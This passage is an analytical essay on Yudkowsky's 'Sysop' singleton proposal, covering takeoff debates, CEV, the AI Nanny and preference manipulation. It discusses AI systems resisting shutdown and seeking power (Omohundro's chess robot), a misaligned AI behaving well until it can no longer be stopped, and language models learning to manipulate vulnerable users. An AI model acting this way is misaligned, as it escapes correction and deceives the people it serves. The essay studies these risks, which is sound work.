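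In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a reader named Russell suggested that if a serial killer filled a solar system with torture chambers, a hundred concerned neighbours could aim "Nicoll-Dyson lasers", weapons powered by the entire output of a star, and tell him to stop. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing, since tortured souls "are not detectable from surface albedo", the share of light that a surface reflects. Russell answered that a healthy society could produce rough accounts of how people use their resources, and that nobody builds on that scale without subcontractors, who might leave a trace.

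Accounts of that kind would reveal a missing planet but little about what a computer was running, because a machine that simulates the weather may use as much power as one that simulates people in agony. To tell them apart, the neighbours would have to inspect the computations, which would require much of the surveillance a Sysop would use. The neighbours could also threaten a polis that was merely unpopular.

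In the same discussion, Yudkowsky argued that many powers kept in balance would spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence if any of them could attack any other. Without a central system of property rights, they would also race each other to seize the rest of the universe. Another reader added that a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, can dissolve itself, but nobody can recall colonists once they have set out.

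A reader named Chris still preferred contending powers, "and lots of incidental casualties", to any singleton he could think of. He expected a tyrant to eventually seize control of a single all-powerful system, leaving little hope of recovering freedom. Hanson instead feared the total war that creating a singleton might require.

### A singleton need not be an AI or a tyranny

The term "singleton" comes from Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, he explains that the single agency at the top must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy (Bostrom, 2005). It must also have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

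A Sysop would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, and a moral code whose followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders. If enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everyone may follow it without any ruler.

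A singleton does not have to make everyone alike. It could contain many kinds of people and organisations pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide how it acts. A superintelligent singleton might be almost impossible to notice in daily life. In an email to the Extropians list, Bostrom pointed out that the hypothesis of a future singleton does not specify the singleton's goals. He wrote that one possible goal is to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

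Any singleton can solve coordination problems for the whole world. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, one state or small group using a technological lead to harm everyone else, and evolution towards outcomes that nobody wants. Yudkowsky's deck is also a coordination problem, since every existing community would be safer if all of them could prevent the launch of an aggressor.

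A hundred AIs that jointly inspected new AIs and punished torturers might be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A reader of *Singletons Rule OK* told Russell that his neighbours with lasers looked like Bostrom's shared moral code. Russell replied that if "singleton" was that broad, people were already living in one, and nobody would object to keeping it. His reply goes too far, because existing states can't prevent every threat to the world order they form. But the exchange exposes an ambiguity in the premise that only a single enforcer will do. If "enforcer" can mean a treaty that its members reliably enforce, the premise is plausible but doesn't specifically support a Sysop. If it means one superintelligent mind, Yudkowsky would also have to show that no treaty could work.

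Bostrom acknowledged the main disadvantage of a singleton, which is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. He also described protections that people would lose. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, better technology may come in from abroad, and its neighbours' success may inspire reform or revolution. The example of the 100 AIs leaves out these protections because it assumes that a ruined community stays ruined. When defence is strong but not perfect, the expected loss with 100 AIs would be less than 1% of the world if some communities could recover with help from their neighbours.

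A good singleton could keep some of these protections by maintaining different societies within itself, as Bostrom suggests. That would help when one of those societies made a mistake, but not when the singleton did.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He cited the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, cities, nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could strengthen the trend, while cryptography might make centralised control harder. The trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, because political units can grow for thousands of years and still leave several rivals.

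He also described more than one route to a singleton. Countries might agree to form one after a catastrophe, much as they founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars. Or a single agency might gain a decisive lead through AI or nanotechnology and use it to prevent others from catching up. The Sysop Scenario depends on this second route.

### Whether the first superintelligence would have a decisive lead

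Yudkowsky gave three reasons for expecting such a lead. The first is speed, since a transistor in 2001 could switch about two billion times a second, while a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, operates about 200 times a second. The second is self-improvement, and the third is nanotechnology, which would free the AI from depending on human factories. He concluded that the first self-modifying AI to exceed human intelligence would have at least the potential for nearly absolute physical power.

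The comparison of speeds is less impressive than it looks. Yudkowsky contrasted 32 processors with a brain of a hundred trillion synapses. Simply multiplying the number of parts by their speed suggests that the brain performs about 300,000 times as many operations per second. Computers have since become far more parallel, but the example shows that fast components alone do not make a fast mind. An AI would also have to wait for factories, laboratories and computer chips until it had replacements for them.

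Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long takeoff lasts. If one project is six months ahead of the next and takeoff takes a week, the first project completes takeoff before the second begins. If takeoff takes ten years, both projects are in takeoff for nine and a half of those years, and the second may overtake the first. Figures on how far ahead the leading AI developer is, or how often a new developer takes the lead, are of little use without an estimate of takeoff speed.

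Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on their shared blog, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their name for a sudden, local intelligence explosion. Hanson accepts that machines may one day surpass people at nearly everything and that the economy may then grow extremely fast, but he doubts that a single project would account for most of that growth.

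Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, described what would have to happen for one team and its AI to overtake everyone else. A small team, with tiny resources by world standards, finds a big improvement to its AI's design. The improved AI helps the team find several more, while everyone else improves much less. The team and its AI become better than the rest of the world combined at some crucial task, such as stealing resources or further innovation. All of this takes between a few hours and a few months.

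Outpacing the rest of the world would be the hard part, because other teams would also have AIs and would be trying just as hard to improve them and to prevent theft. Hanson thinks intelligence is a collection of many skills that each need their own improvements, so he sees no way for one discovery to improve them all. He compares people who expect one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it, when industry actually required thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

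This is a good reason to doubt that a small project could do everything by itself, but it is less persuasive against a project that begins with a large share of the world's best AI. Such a project could have many copies of its AI working on many skills at once. Secrecy would also matter, because knowledge spreads across borders, which helps explain why the most advanced country does not pull further ahead of the others every year. A project that kept its discoveries secret would stop them from spreading, but it would also give up the money it could make by selling them.

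Hanson bases his forecast on the history of economic growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the next great transition to take roughly a decade, with another, to even faster growth, perhaps a year or two later. He thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal whether AIs are doing what their makers want. The critique questions the basis for extending the pattern of past transitions to this one. The objection is fair, because history offers only a handful of transitions on that scale and none involved a new kind of mind.

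If capability remained spread out, Hanson would expect society to control AIs much as it controls firms and cities. Organisations are already more powerful than most individuals, and arguably smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. He grants that these might fail against a system that quickly became more powerful than everyone else combined, and that safety would then depend on the system's initial design. He and Yudkowsky agree on what would follow from such a decisive lead, but not on how likely it is.

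Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, also reject the picture of one enormous mind improving itself. They expect advanced AI to be plural, social and closely entangled with people, by analogy with earlier evolutionary transitions. Like Hanson's argument from growth modes, theirs rests on a few very different events.

### How fast improvement could go

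In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that machine intelligence would grow explosively at all, whereas Hanson's doubt is about whether such growth would be confined to one project. Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude.

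Thorstad begins by showing how strong that claim is. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

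Growth of that kind tends to stop well before infinity. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model of the time implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth has slowed instead. Thorstad concludes that a period of fast growth isn't enough to show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and that people who predict one need unusually good evidence.

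He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The density of computer chips kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only through huge increases in research money and staff, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

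The case of the chips can support either side. Improvements took more and more research effort, but progress continued for more than 40 years because the supply of effort grew fast enough. AIs that can do research add to that supply. Thorstad's argument therefore leaves open whether the extra effort from better AIs would grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to answer this with economic models. They represent AI progress as a network of causes with feedback loops. In one loop, better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. The strength of each link is measured by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

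Suppose that a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and that this leads to a further 6% improvement in AI. Each improvement is then 60% as large as the one before, so the next rounds add 3.6% and about 2.2%, and the total levels off at roughly 25%. If each improvement were instead 110% as large as the one before, progress would accelerate until something weakened one of the links between AI and research. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would do that, so the model can accommodate Thorstad's objection.

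Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that they appear to be getting stronger. This counts against the idea that a hard takeoff had already begun by September 2026. It is weaker evidence against one in the following years, since a loop that is getting stronger may eventually sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad progress, because AIs could become much better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. An AI with only narrow gains could not run the solar system.

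Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not guarantee a single winner, because it could speed up every leading project at once. Whether one project pulls away depends largely on the shape of the growth. If two projects double their capability every six months and one starts six months ahead, it will always be twice as capable as the other. Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio between them increases. In the simplest case, a leader whose curve reaches infinity after 18 months starts only about 6% ahead of a rival whose curve does so after 19. The leader is twice as capable after 17 months, and eleven times as capable three days before its curve reaches infinity.

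The disagreement about concentration therefore depends partly on the disagreement about speed. If growth is exponential, a small early lead stays small, and Hanson's picture of many competing powers is reasonable. If growth is hyperbolic for long enough, a one-month lead could be decisive, unless rivals copy the leader's discoveries or act against it. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with both, and Yudkowsky's first premise remains a conjecture.

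### What would defeat the argument

Yudkowsky was ready to drop his prediction if the two dangers turned out not to be real, or if a Sysop would not remove them. He would have reason to drop it, for example, if attackers turned out to need the help of many neighbours and those neighbours could see what was happening inside each polis, or if AIs could make a reliable treaty with each other.

One of the claims he thought would decide the matter in favour of many civilisations is that no single entity can be trusted with power. Whether that is true depends on how well the entity's makers could give it the right goals. Another claim is that it is unsafe to depend on a single entity. Judging by the example of the 100 AIs, this seems true if defence is strong and the AIs have different flaws, but false if one aggressor can conquer everyone.

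He also mentioned that people who hate Sysops might suffer more from frustration under one than people in hell polises would suffer without one. This would require very few victims or a great deal of resentment. Some people would also object that mild resentment, however widespread, can never outweigh torture, and no measurement could settle whether they are right.

The Transition Guide would have to judge most of these questions without knowing the answers, because nobody would have tested the best possible weapons against the best possible defences while it still had its lead. If it waited to find out and defence proved stronger, it might be too late to stop the first hell polis. If it acted at once, it would take control of everyone to prevent dangers that might not exist, although a Guide that remained Friendly could give up that control when it learned of its mistake.

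## Whose wishes the system would carry out

How good a single administrator would be depends on its goals. In 2001 Yudkowsky put respect for each person's volition first and treated power, including a Sysop's, only as a means of serving that volition.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, however, Yudkowsky called the rules about volition "interim results", to be followed while the AI worked out something better. He wanted the final version to rest on the mental machinery that all humans share and use to form their moral views, so that the programmers' own opinions would have no special weight. He imagined that if everyone's preferences were combined, the selfish ones would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while the altruistic ones would add up.

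He illustrated this with two children and a candy bar. If the boy wants all of it and the girl wants to split it evenly, giving him three-quarters isn't a fair compromise. Similarly, if 95% of humanity thinks equal shares are fair and each of the other 5% wants the whole solar system for themselves, the 5% shouldn't affect the result. The method works here because the wishes of the 5% conflict with each other. It would work less well against a large group that agreed on something nasty, such as banning a minority's religion.

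### Whether only humans are corrupted by power

Most people would hesitate to give any agent this much power, however good its goals seemed at first. Yudkowsky thought this hesitation came from experience with humans and need not apply to other minds. He imagined four equally able candidates for chief of a prehistoric tribe. The first admits he wants the perks. The second wants to help the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to help, and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it.

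A candidate who sincerely but mistakenly believes he seeks power for others has an advantage, because he can make grand promises without being caught lying. Over many generations, evolution would therefore favour people who seek power with this belief. An AI without that history would have no such tendency. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of some random tadpole as in favour of itself. He granted that malfunctions might favour the AI's own internals more often than tadpoles. For example, an AI might come to value its internal record of success more than success itself.

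This is a plausible account of why power corrupts people, but it assumes an AI that programmers design piece by piece. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. A model could pick up a human habit by imitation, without the evolution that produced it. Yudkowsky also listed the conditions needed for self-serving beliefs to evolve again: competition and cooperation, opportunities to lie, and outward signs of belief that are hard to fake. He thought nobody could create these conditions by accident. Training on ratings comes closer to creating them than he expected, because answers compete for approval and a false one can win by sounding sincere. This weakens the argument that today's models can't be corrupted, though it doesn't show that they can be.

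### Why almost any goal favours gaining power

An AI could also misuse power without being corrupted by it or wanting it for its own sake. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to get more computing power, because that would help it play better.

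Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. He called this "instrumental convergence". His list of such means includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not become benevolent just because it was intelligent.

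Suppose a corridor leads left to a single room and right to a hall with three more rooms. If an agent's goal is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, it should turn right three times out of four. Being switched off is like the single room because it suits few goals, and having power is like the hall because it suits many. This comparison doesn't show that every agent will take everything it can. *Instrumental Divergence* (J. Dmitri Gallow, 2024) analyses agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found that they tend to preserve those desires and keep more choices open, but he found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list of widely useful goals.

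Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2001. He pointed out that an AI with almost any open-ended goal could further that goal by turning the whole solar system, including human bodies, into computers. It would do so even for a tiny gain unless its goals gave it a reason not to. He also noted exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to shut itself down.

Yudkowsky denied that convergence was a "killer problem" for Friendly AI. A Friendly AI would want power only as a means, so it would not use it in ways that defeated its purpose, just as someone building a tower would not take the bottom block to put on top. This reply is sound, but only if the AI's goals are right. An AI with the wrong goals would have the same reasons to gain power and no reason to be careful with it. So even if Yudkowsky was right that power corrupts only humans, that is little reassurance.

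Good behaviour before takeoff would not prove that an AI has good goals. Yudkowsky observed that any intelligent agent gains from cooperating with approximate equals who could hurt it, even if its ultimate goal is to exterminate them. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that while people can still stop it, a good AI always behaves well and a bad one does so 95% of the time. Seeing the AI behave well should then raise an observer's confidence that its goals are good from 50% to only about 51%.

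He proposed a harder test, the "wisdom tournament", in which the AI simulates what it would have done with half its mind shut down, with false information, or with an urge to kill. This could reveal weaknesses that the AI isn't trying to hide. It is less useful against an AI that is trying to pass, because the AI runs the simulation itself.

### Three later approaches

Later writers proposed other goals for a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky replaced his own 2001 account with "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI Nanny" that would keep the world stable for a while. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared an "oracle" that answers questions and a "genie" that obeys commands with a "sovereign" that acts on its own.

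| System | What it aims at | How much it decides | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they were wiser | Whatever those wishes agree on | When people can vote wisely for themselves, or sooner if those wishes reject it |
| AI Nanny | Keeping humanity safe while it learns more | Which technologies are too dangerous, and how to end disease and scarcity | Within 200 years |
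| Oracle | Correct answers | Only what to answer | After each answer |
| Genie | Carrying out a command | How to carry it out | After each command |
| Sovereign | Broad, long-term objectives | Anything its mandate covers | At no set time |

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. This is a significant change from 2001, because Fred has not consented to box B and may protest when he gets it.

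The proposal applies the same idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and would later be horrified at what he had wanted. The AI would not count the murder among Fred's wishes.

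Such predictions could go badly wrong, so Yudkowsky described three reasons for the AI to hold back. "Spread" is uncertainty about what a person would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until he has one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. All three should count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing it. If our wisest future selves would probably value cheesecake greatly, for reasons nobody can understand today, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not make them fill their lives with cheesecake.

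The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference was, as well as how many people held it. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If influence were the number of people multiplied by the strength of their preference, the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much to win. Yudkowsky gave no formula, and he soon doubted whether rules of this kind belonged in the first version, because too much compromise might make that version hard to replace.

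He wanted people to be able to replace the scheme. He called it an "initial dynamic", a starting process that uses people's extrapolated wishes to decide what should come next. The result might be a constitution, another kind of AI, or no AI. He guessed that people would want emergency help and a few simple background rules, like laws of nature, while they ran their own lives. As people became wiser, their votes would come to match their extrapolated wishes, and they could vote directly.

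People's extrapolated wishes might have nothing in common. In that case, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He was hopeful that they would overlap because hatreds tend to cancel out and goodwill tends to add up. Indians who hate Pakistanis and Pakistanis who hate Indians want opposite things, whereas Gandhi's love for everyone is compatible with Martin Luther King's. People might also agree more once they had the facts. But some hatreds don't cancel out, such as the contempt of a large majority for a small group that nobody else defends.

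That possibility leads to the main objection, that the majority might tyrannise everyone else. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people turn out to be kind, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone create and torture minds on their own computer, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions. He admitted that his design did not rule this out.

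A correspondent suggested that some rights should not depend on a vote. Yudkowsky replied that if the programmers wrote the rights in, they would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also rejected starting with a separate system for each person's wishes, because somebody would first have to decide who counts as a person and how people may affect one another, and that decision would be permanent. A six-month-old baby, for example, has no wish to grow into an adult, so an AI that followed only the baby's wishes might turn the baby into something else. He thought that people who began with a collective system could later choose individual ones, but that people who began with individual systems could not later choose a collective one.

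This is a good reason not to fix the details too early, but it doesn't answer the objection. The 20% could get individual rights later only if the 80% agreed, and in his example the 80% might already have voted to exclude the 20% from the decision.

Yudkowsky also proposed a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. The programmers could switch off an attempt but not steer it. He allowed them perhaps three tries at a definition. Choosing among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

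Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, which would make the judge's job very difficult. An American in 1800 who saw America in 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage, and even some abolitionists might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to such marriages. The judge would block moral progress if he rejected every future that horrified him, but he might approve a disaster if he learned to overlook his horror.

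### The AI Nanny

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, Goertzel (2012) suggested a less ambitious system that would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a large number of robots, and prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel thought people might come to want such a system as protection against dangerous AI, nanotechnology and engineered organisms.

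The system would be programmed with strong inhibitions against changing its programmed goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The obvious objection is that anyone able to build a reliable Nanny could probably build a Friendly AI, because the Nanny would need to understand what people would oppose, stay within its limits while controlling much of the world, and choose a trustworthy successor. But an AI that improves slowly has fewer chances to corrupt its goals, and its makers have more time to notice mistakes. Goertzel also wanted the Nanny to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. They could only suggest a better interpretation, however, so if the goals themselves were wrong,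 the inhibition against changing them would keep the error in place.

The deadline is an advantage over a permanent ruler, but it doesn't return power to people, since the Nanny's successor would be a more capable AI. The rule about majorities also has a weakness, because Goertzel's robots include teachers, and a Nanny that educates everyone for several generations could greatly affect what the majority opposes.

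### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares kinds of AI by how much they may do between human decisions. An oracle only answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, which seems safest. People could use an untrustworthy oracle for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. But if they asked it how to reform the courts, they might not discover for decades that the answer was bad. An oracle could also choose its answers for their effects on the reader, as Vinge's prisoner did with his "helpful advice". And whoever controlled the oracle could use it to gain power over everyone else.

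A genie waits for a new order after each job, so its owner can in principle stop when things go wrong. But a genie that followed orders literally would be dangerous, since it might end traffic jams by destroying the cars. A useful genie has to work out what its owner means and would approve of. Bostrom concluded that a genie good enough to be safe is not very different from a sovereign. Asking the genie to describe the likely results before acting would help, though the owner might not understand the description.

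The main objection to a sovereign is that it doesn't wait for orders, so a mistake in its goals may be permanent. In reply, Bostrom pointed out that a sovereign need not obey anyone in particular. A genie makes its owner extremely powerful, even if the owner is a tyrant, whereas a sovereign could be built to serve everybody. Which is safer depends on whether bad owners or bad goals are the greater danger. A Sysop would act as a sovereign when enforcing the rules, but more like a genie when citizens make requests.

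### Satisfying people by changing them

All these systems would use people's wishes as a guide and could also change those wishes. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used a requirement of consent to rule out the extreme case, in which an AI satisfies people by altering their brains.

In May 2002, a correspondent named Eugen Leitl described two ways a Sysop could prevent violence. With a "hard bound", a man who tries to poke out his neighbour's eye finds that he can't. With a "soft bound", the system has guided his mind so that he never wants to. Yudkowsky accepted the hard bound but called the soft one "pure evil and grossly unnecessary". He said Friendliness belonged in the system beneath the citizens, not in the citizens themselves.

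He also argued that programmers would not have to specify Friendliness completely in advance, because an unambiguous reference to it would be enough. For example, before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a programmer who didn't know whether it was true could have told an AI to find out. The AI could not have changed whether the theorem was true, but an AI told to find out what people want and provide it can change what they want.

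Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI consults people's future wishes, but its actions will be among the main things that shape those wishes. Yudkowsky called this an "order-of-evaluation problem" and said he was still thinking about it. He wanted the AI to help without arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning. This would limit its influence through words, but it would still shape people's wishes through the world it made for them.

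The veto is also harder to apply to gradual changes. Suppose Ana rates an evening playing the cello at 6 and an evening watching short videos at 4, and a system could shift her tastes until the cello is worth 1 and the videos 9. If it described the whole change and asked permission, she would probably refuse. But it could make the change in a hundred steps, each lowering the cello by 0.05 and raising the videos by the same amount. She would prefer the cello until the twentieth step, when both would be worth 5. After that she would prefer the videos and might welcome the remaining eighty steps. To protect her, the veto would have to work during the first twenty steps, when each change seems too small to bother about.

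### Which of Ana's tastes should count

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) put this problem into mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function scores each possible outcome by how good it is. Most methods for training an AI to serve someone assume that the person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time, including in response to the AI's actions. The AI might try to maximise the sum over time of R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ), where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the AI's action and θₜ represents the person's tastes. It can increase this sum by serving the tastes the person has, or by replacing them with tastes that are easier to satisfy.

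For Ana, suppose the system must either leave her tastes alone and let her play, or shift them and show her videos.

| Judged by | Leave her alone | Shift her tastes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier tastes | 6 | 4 | Leave her alone |
| The tastes she has at the time | 6 | 9 | Shift them |
| The tastes she would have after the shift | 1 | 9 | Shift them |
| The average of her earlier and shifted tastes | 3.5 | 6.5 | Shift them |

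The average rewards the system for creating strong tastes, even though it looks like a fair compromise between the two Anas. The system could always justify a change by making her want the result intensely enough. A stricter rule that still counts both Anas would allow a change only if she would approve of it under both her earlier and her later tastes. Her earlier tastes would then block the shift, as consent was supposed to do.

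Swapping the two options reveals a problem with that rule. Suppose Ana now prefers the videos, 6 to 4, and a year of good teaching would make her value the cello at 9 and the videos at 1. Many people would welcome that change, and it is roughly what music teachers try to achieve. But the numbers in the table stay the same, so a rule that uses only those numbers can't stop the system from hooking her on videos without also stopping it from teaching her to love the cello.

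Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means to serve a person whose tastes can change. Under some, the AI serves the tastes she has at the start or the end, or those she would have developed without it. Another requires every version of her to prefer what the AI does to its doing nothing. They found that each definition either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. Comparing Ana with how she would have developed without the AI would be especially difficult under a Sysop, because the Sysop would affect every part of her life.

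They also considered making the system look less far ahead. If shifting Ana's tastes takes one unpleasant evening, worth only 3 to her, the system gains nothing by doing so over one or two evenings. Over three evenings it would score 21 by shifting her tastes and 18 by leaving them alone, and over ten it would score 84 and 60. A system that considers only tonight would therefore have no incentive to change her tastes. But it would also have no incentive to help her practise for a concert next month, and it might still change her tastes by accident.

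In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and behaved properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can reward manipulation, but not how often real people are manipulated.

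An AI using Ana's extrapolated volition might tell her two cases apart by working out which change she would endorse if she knew more and understood herself better. This is more promising than any rule based on the table, because it uses information the table leaves out. The AI would still have to separate what Ana would learn from what it could merely talk her into, and she would find it hard to detect a mistake afterwards.

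Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a different reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as such. For example, a music teacher may try to change a pupil's taste in music, but a doctor should not use an appointment to change a patient's. Such standards could permit the cello lessons and forbid the video scheme even though the numbers match.

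This works best when systems have narrow roles and people can discuss the standards independently. A Sysop would have almost every role at once, including running the networks people would use to discuss its standards.

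## Freedom, exit and correction under a system no one can overrule

People under a bad government can vote it out, take it to court, emigrate or, as a last resort, rebel. Under a Sysop, none of these would work unless the Sysop allowed it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues relied on the system to correct itself. In August 2001 Atkins wrote that a Friendly AI that had become a Sysop could still change its mind if the arrangement failed or it discovered a better one. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things but does not limit what people build on top of it.

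The comparison fits the limits themselves better than it fits how people would correct them. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment to the Constitution, and three-quarters of the states can ratify it. Americans used this procedure to abolish slavery, which the original text had protected. A Sysop's citizens could only give it reasons to change a limit, and the Sysop would decide whether those reasons were good enough.

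### The challenge to name one concrete thing

In March 2001 Yudkowsky answered complaints like Worley's, about losing control of one's own matter, with his "Standing Challenge". He asked critics to name one specific thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would prevent. "Having nanobots fully under my control" did not count, because he wanted to know what they would do with the nanobots. He claimed that nobody would lose any freedom.

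The word "ought" makes the challenge very hard to meet. Yudkowsky can answer that a Sysop would allow anything harmless a critic names, and that nobody ought to be able to do anything that hurts somebody. Bradbury offered his self-dismantling girlfriend as an answer, but Yudkowsky was not sure whether a Sysop should forbid anyone to make her. So a critic could meet the challenge only by showing that a Sysop would make a mistake, and nobody could show that about a machine that did not exist.

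Yudkowsky's earlier view of freedom fits the Sysop less well. In February 1999 he defined freedom as "the ability to make choices based on knowledge" and wrote that a government violates it by forcing him to serve ends that a small group of other people think are right. A Sysop would also stop people from doing things they were sure were right. Yudkowsky could reply that the Sysop, unlike the government, really would know better, but then the defence of the Sysop would depend on its judgment and no longer on the claim that it takes nothing away.

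### A guardian that has to last for ever

Jim Fehlinger answered the challenge the same day with what he called a reason to be nervous. He argued that a Sysop would have to keep improving itself, possibly forever, to stay ahead of clients who will want to become more numerous and more intelligent. Over that time it might change in some way nobody foresaw and need "a mid-Eternity course correction". It would also be more rigid than its clients in one respect, because it would have to remain their protector whatever else changed, unless it was designed to stop or destroy itself once they had developed far enough.

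If a Sysop has a one-in-a-million chance each year of going permanently wrong, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a million years. To stay safe forever, it would have to keep reducing the yearly risk fast enough that the total risk stayed small.

Fehlinger then asked whether a client could permanently leave the Sysop by splitting off a universe of her own, whether she could take a friend, and whether all the clients could leave together if they agreed unanimously. He was thinking of Egan's novel *Permutation City*, whose characters live in a computed universe called Elysium. Elysium fails when the inhabitants of a simulated world inside it find a theory that explains their world without Elysium's residents.

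Yudkowsky replied that if a catastrophe of that kind broke the arrangement, the AI would give up the role of Sysop and Fehlinger could leave in his "lifeboat". Torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, but the alternative would be extinction. Yudkowsky considered such a catastrophe totally implausible.

This answers the worry that the arrangement might fail while the AI's goals and judgment stay sound. Fehlinger also worried that the Sysop itself might "get a little dotty", and a damaged mind would have trouble noticing its own damage. Yudkowsky's lifeboat doesn't help much in that case, because it is available only after the Sysop has recognised the failure.

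The freedom to leave is a weak check on a ruler if leaving requires the ruler's agreement. By 1961, roughly three million people had left East Germany without needing to convince its government that it was governing badly. The losses forced the government to respond, but it did so by building the Berlin Wall to keep people in.

Yudkowsky had a serious reason for restricting exit, since people who left could create others and torture them. That is a strong reason to stop a lone emigrant who wants privacy to do such things. It is weaker against Fehlinger's third case, in which everyone leaves together. Everyone alive at the time would be leaving willingly, so a standard based on volition seems to support letting them go. The remaining objection is that their future children would have no superintelligence to protect them, but neither does any child born today. Yudkowsky did not address this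 case separately.

### An enlightened despot

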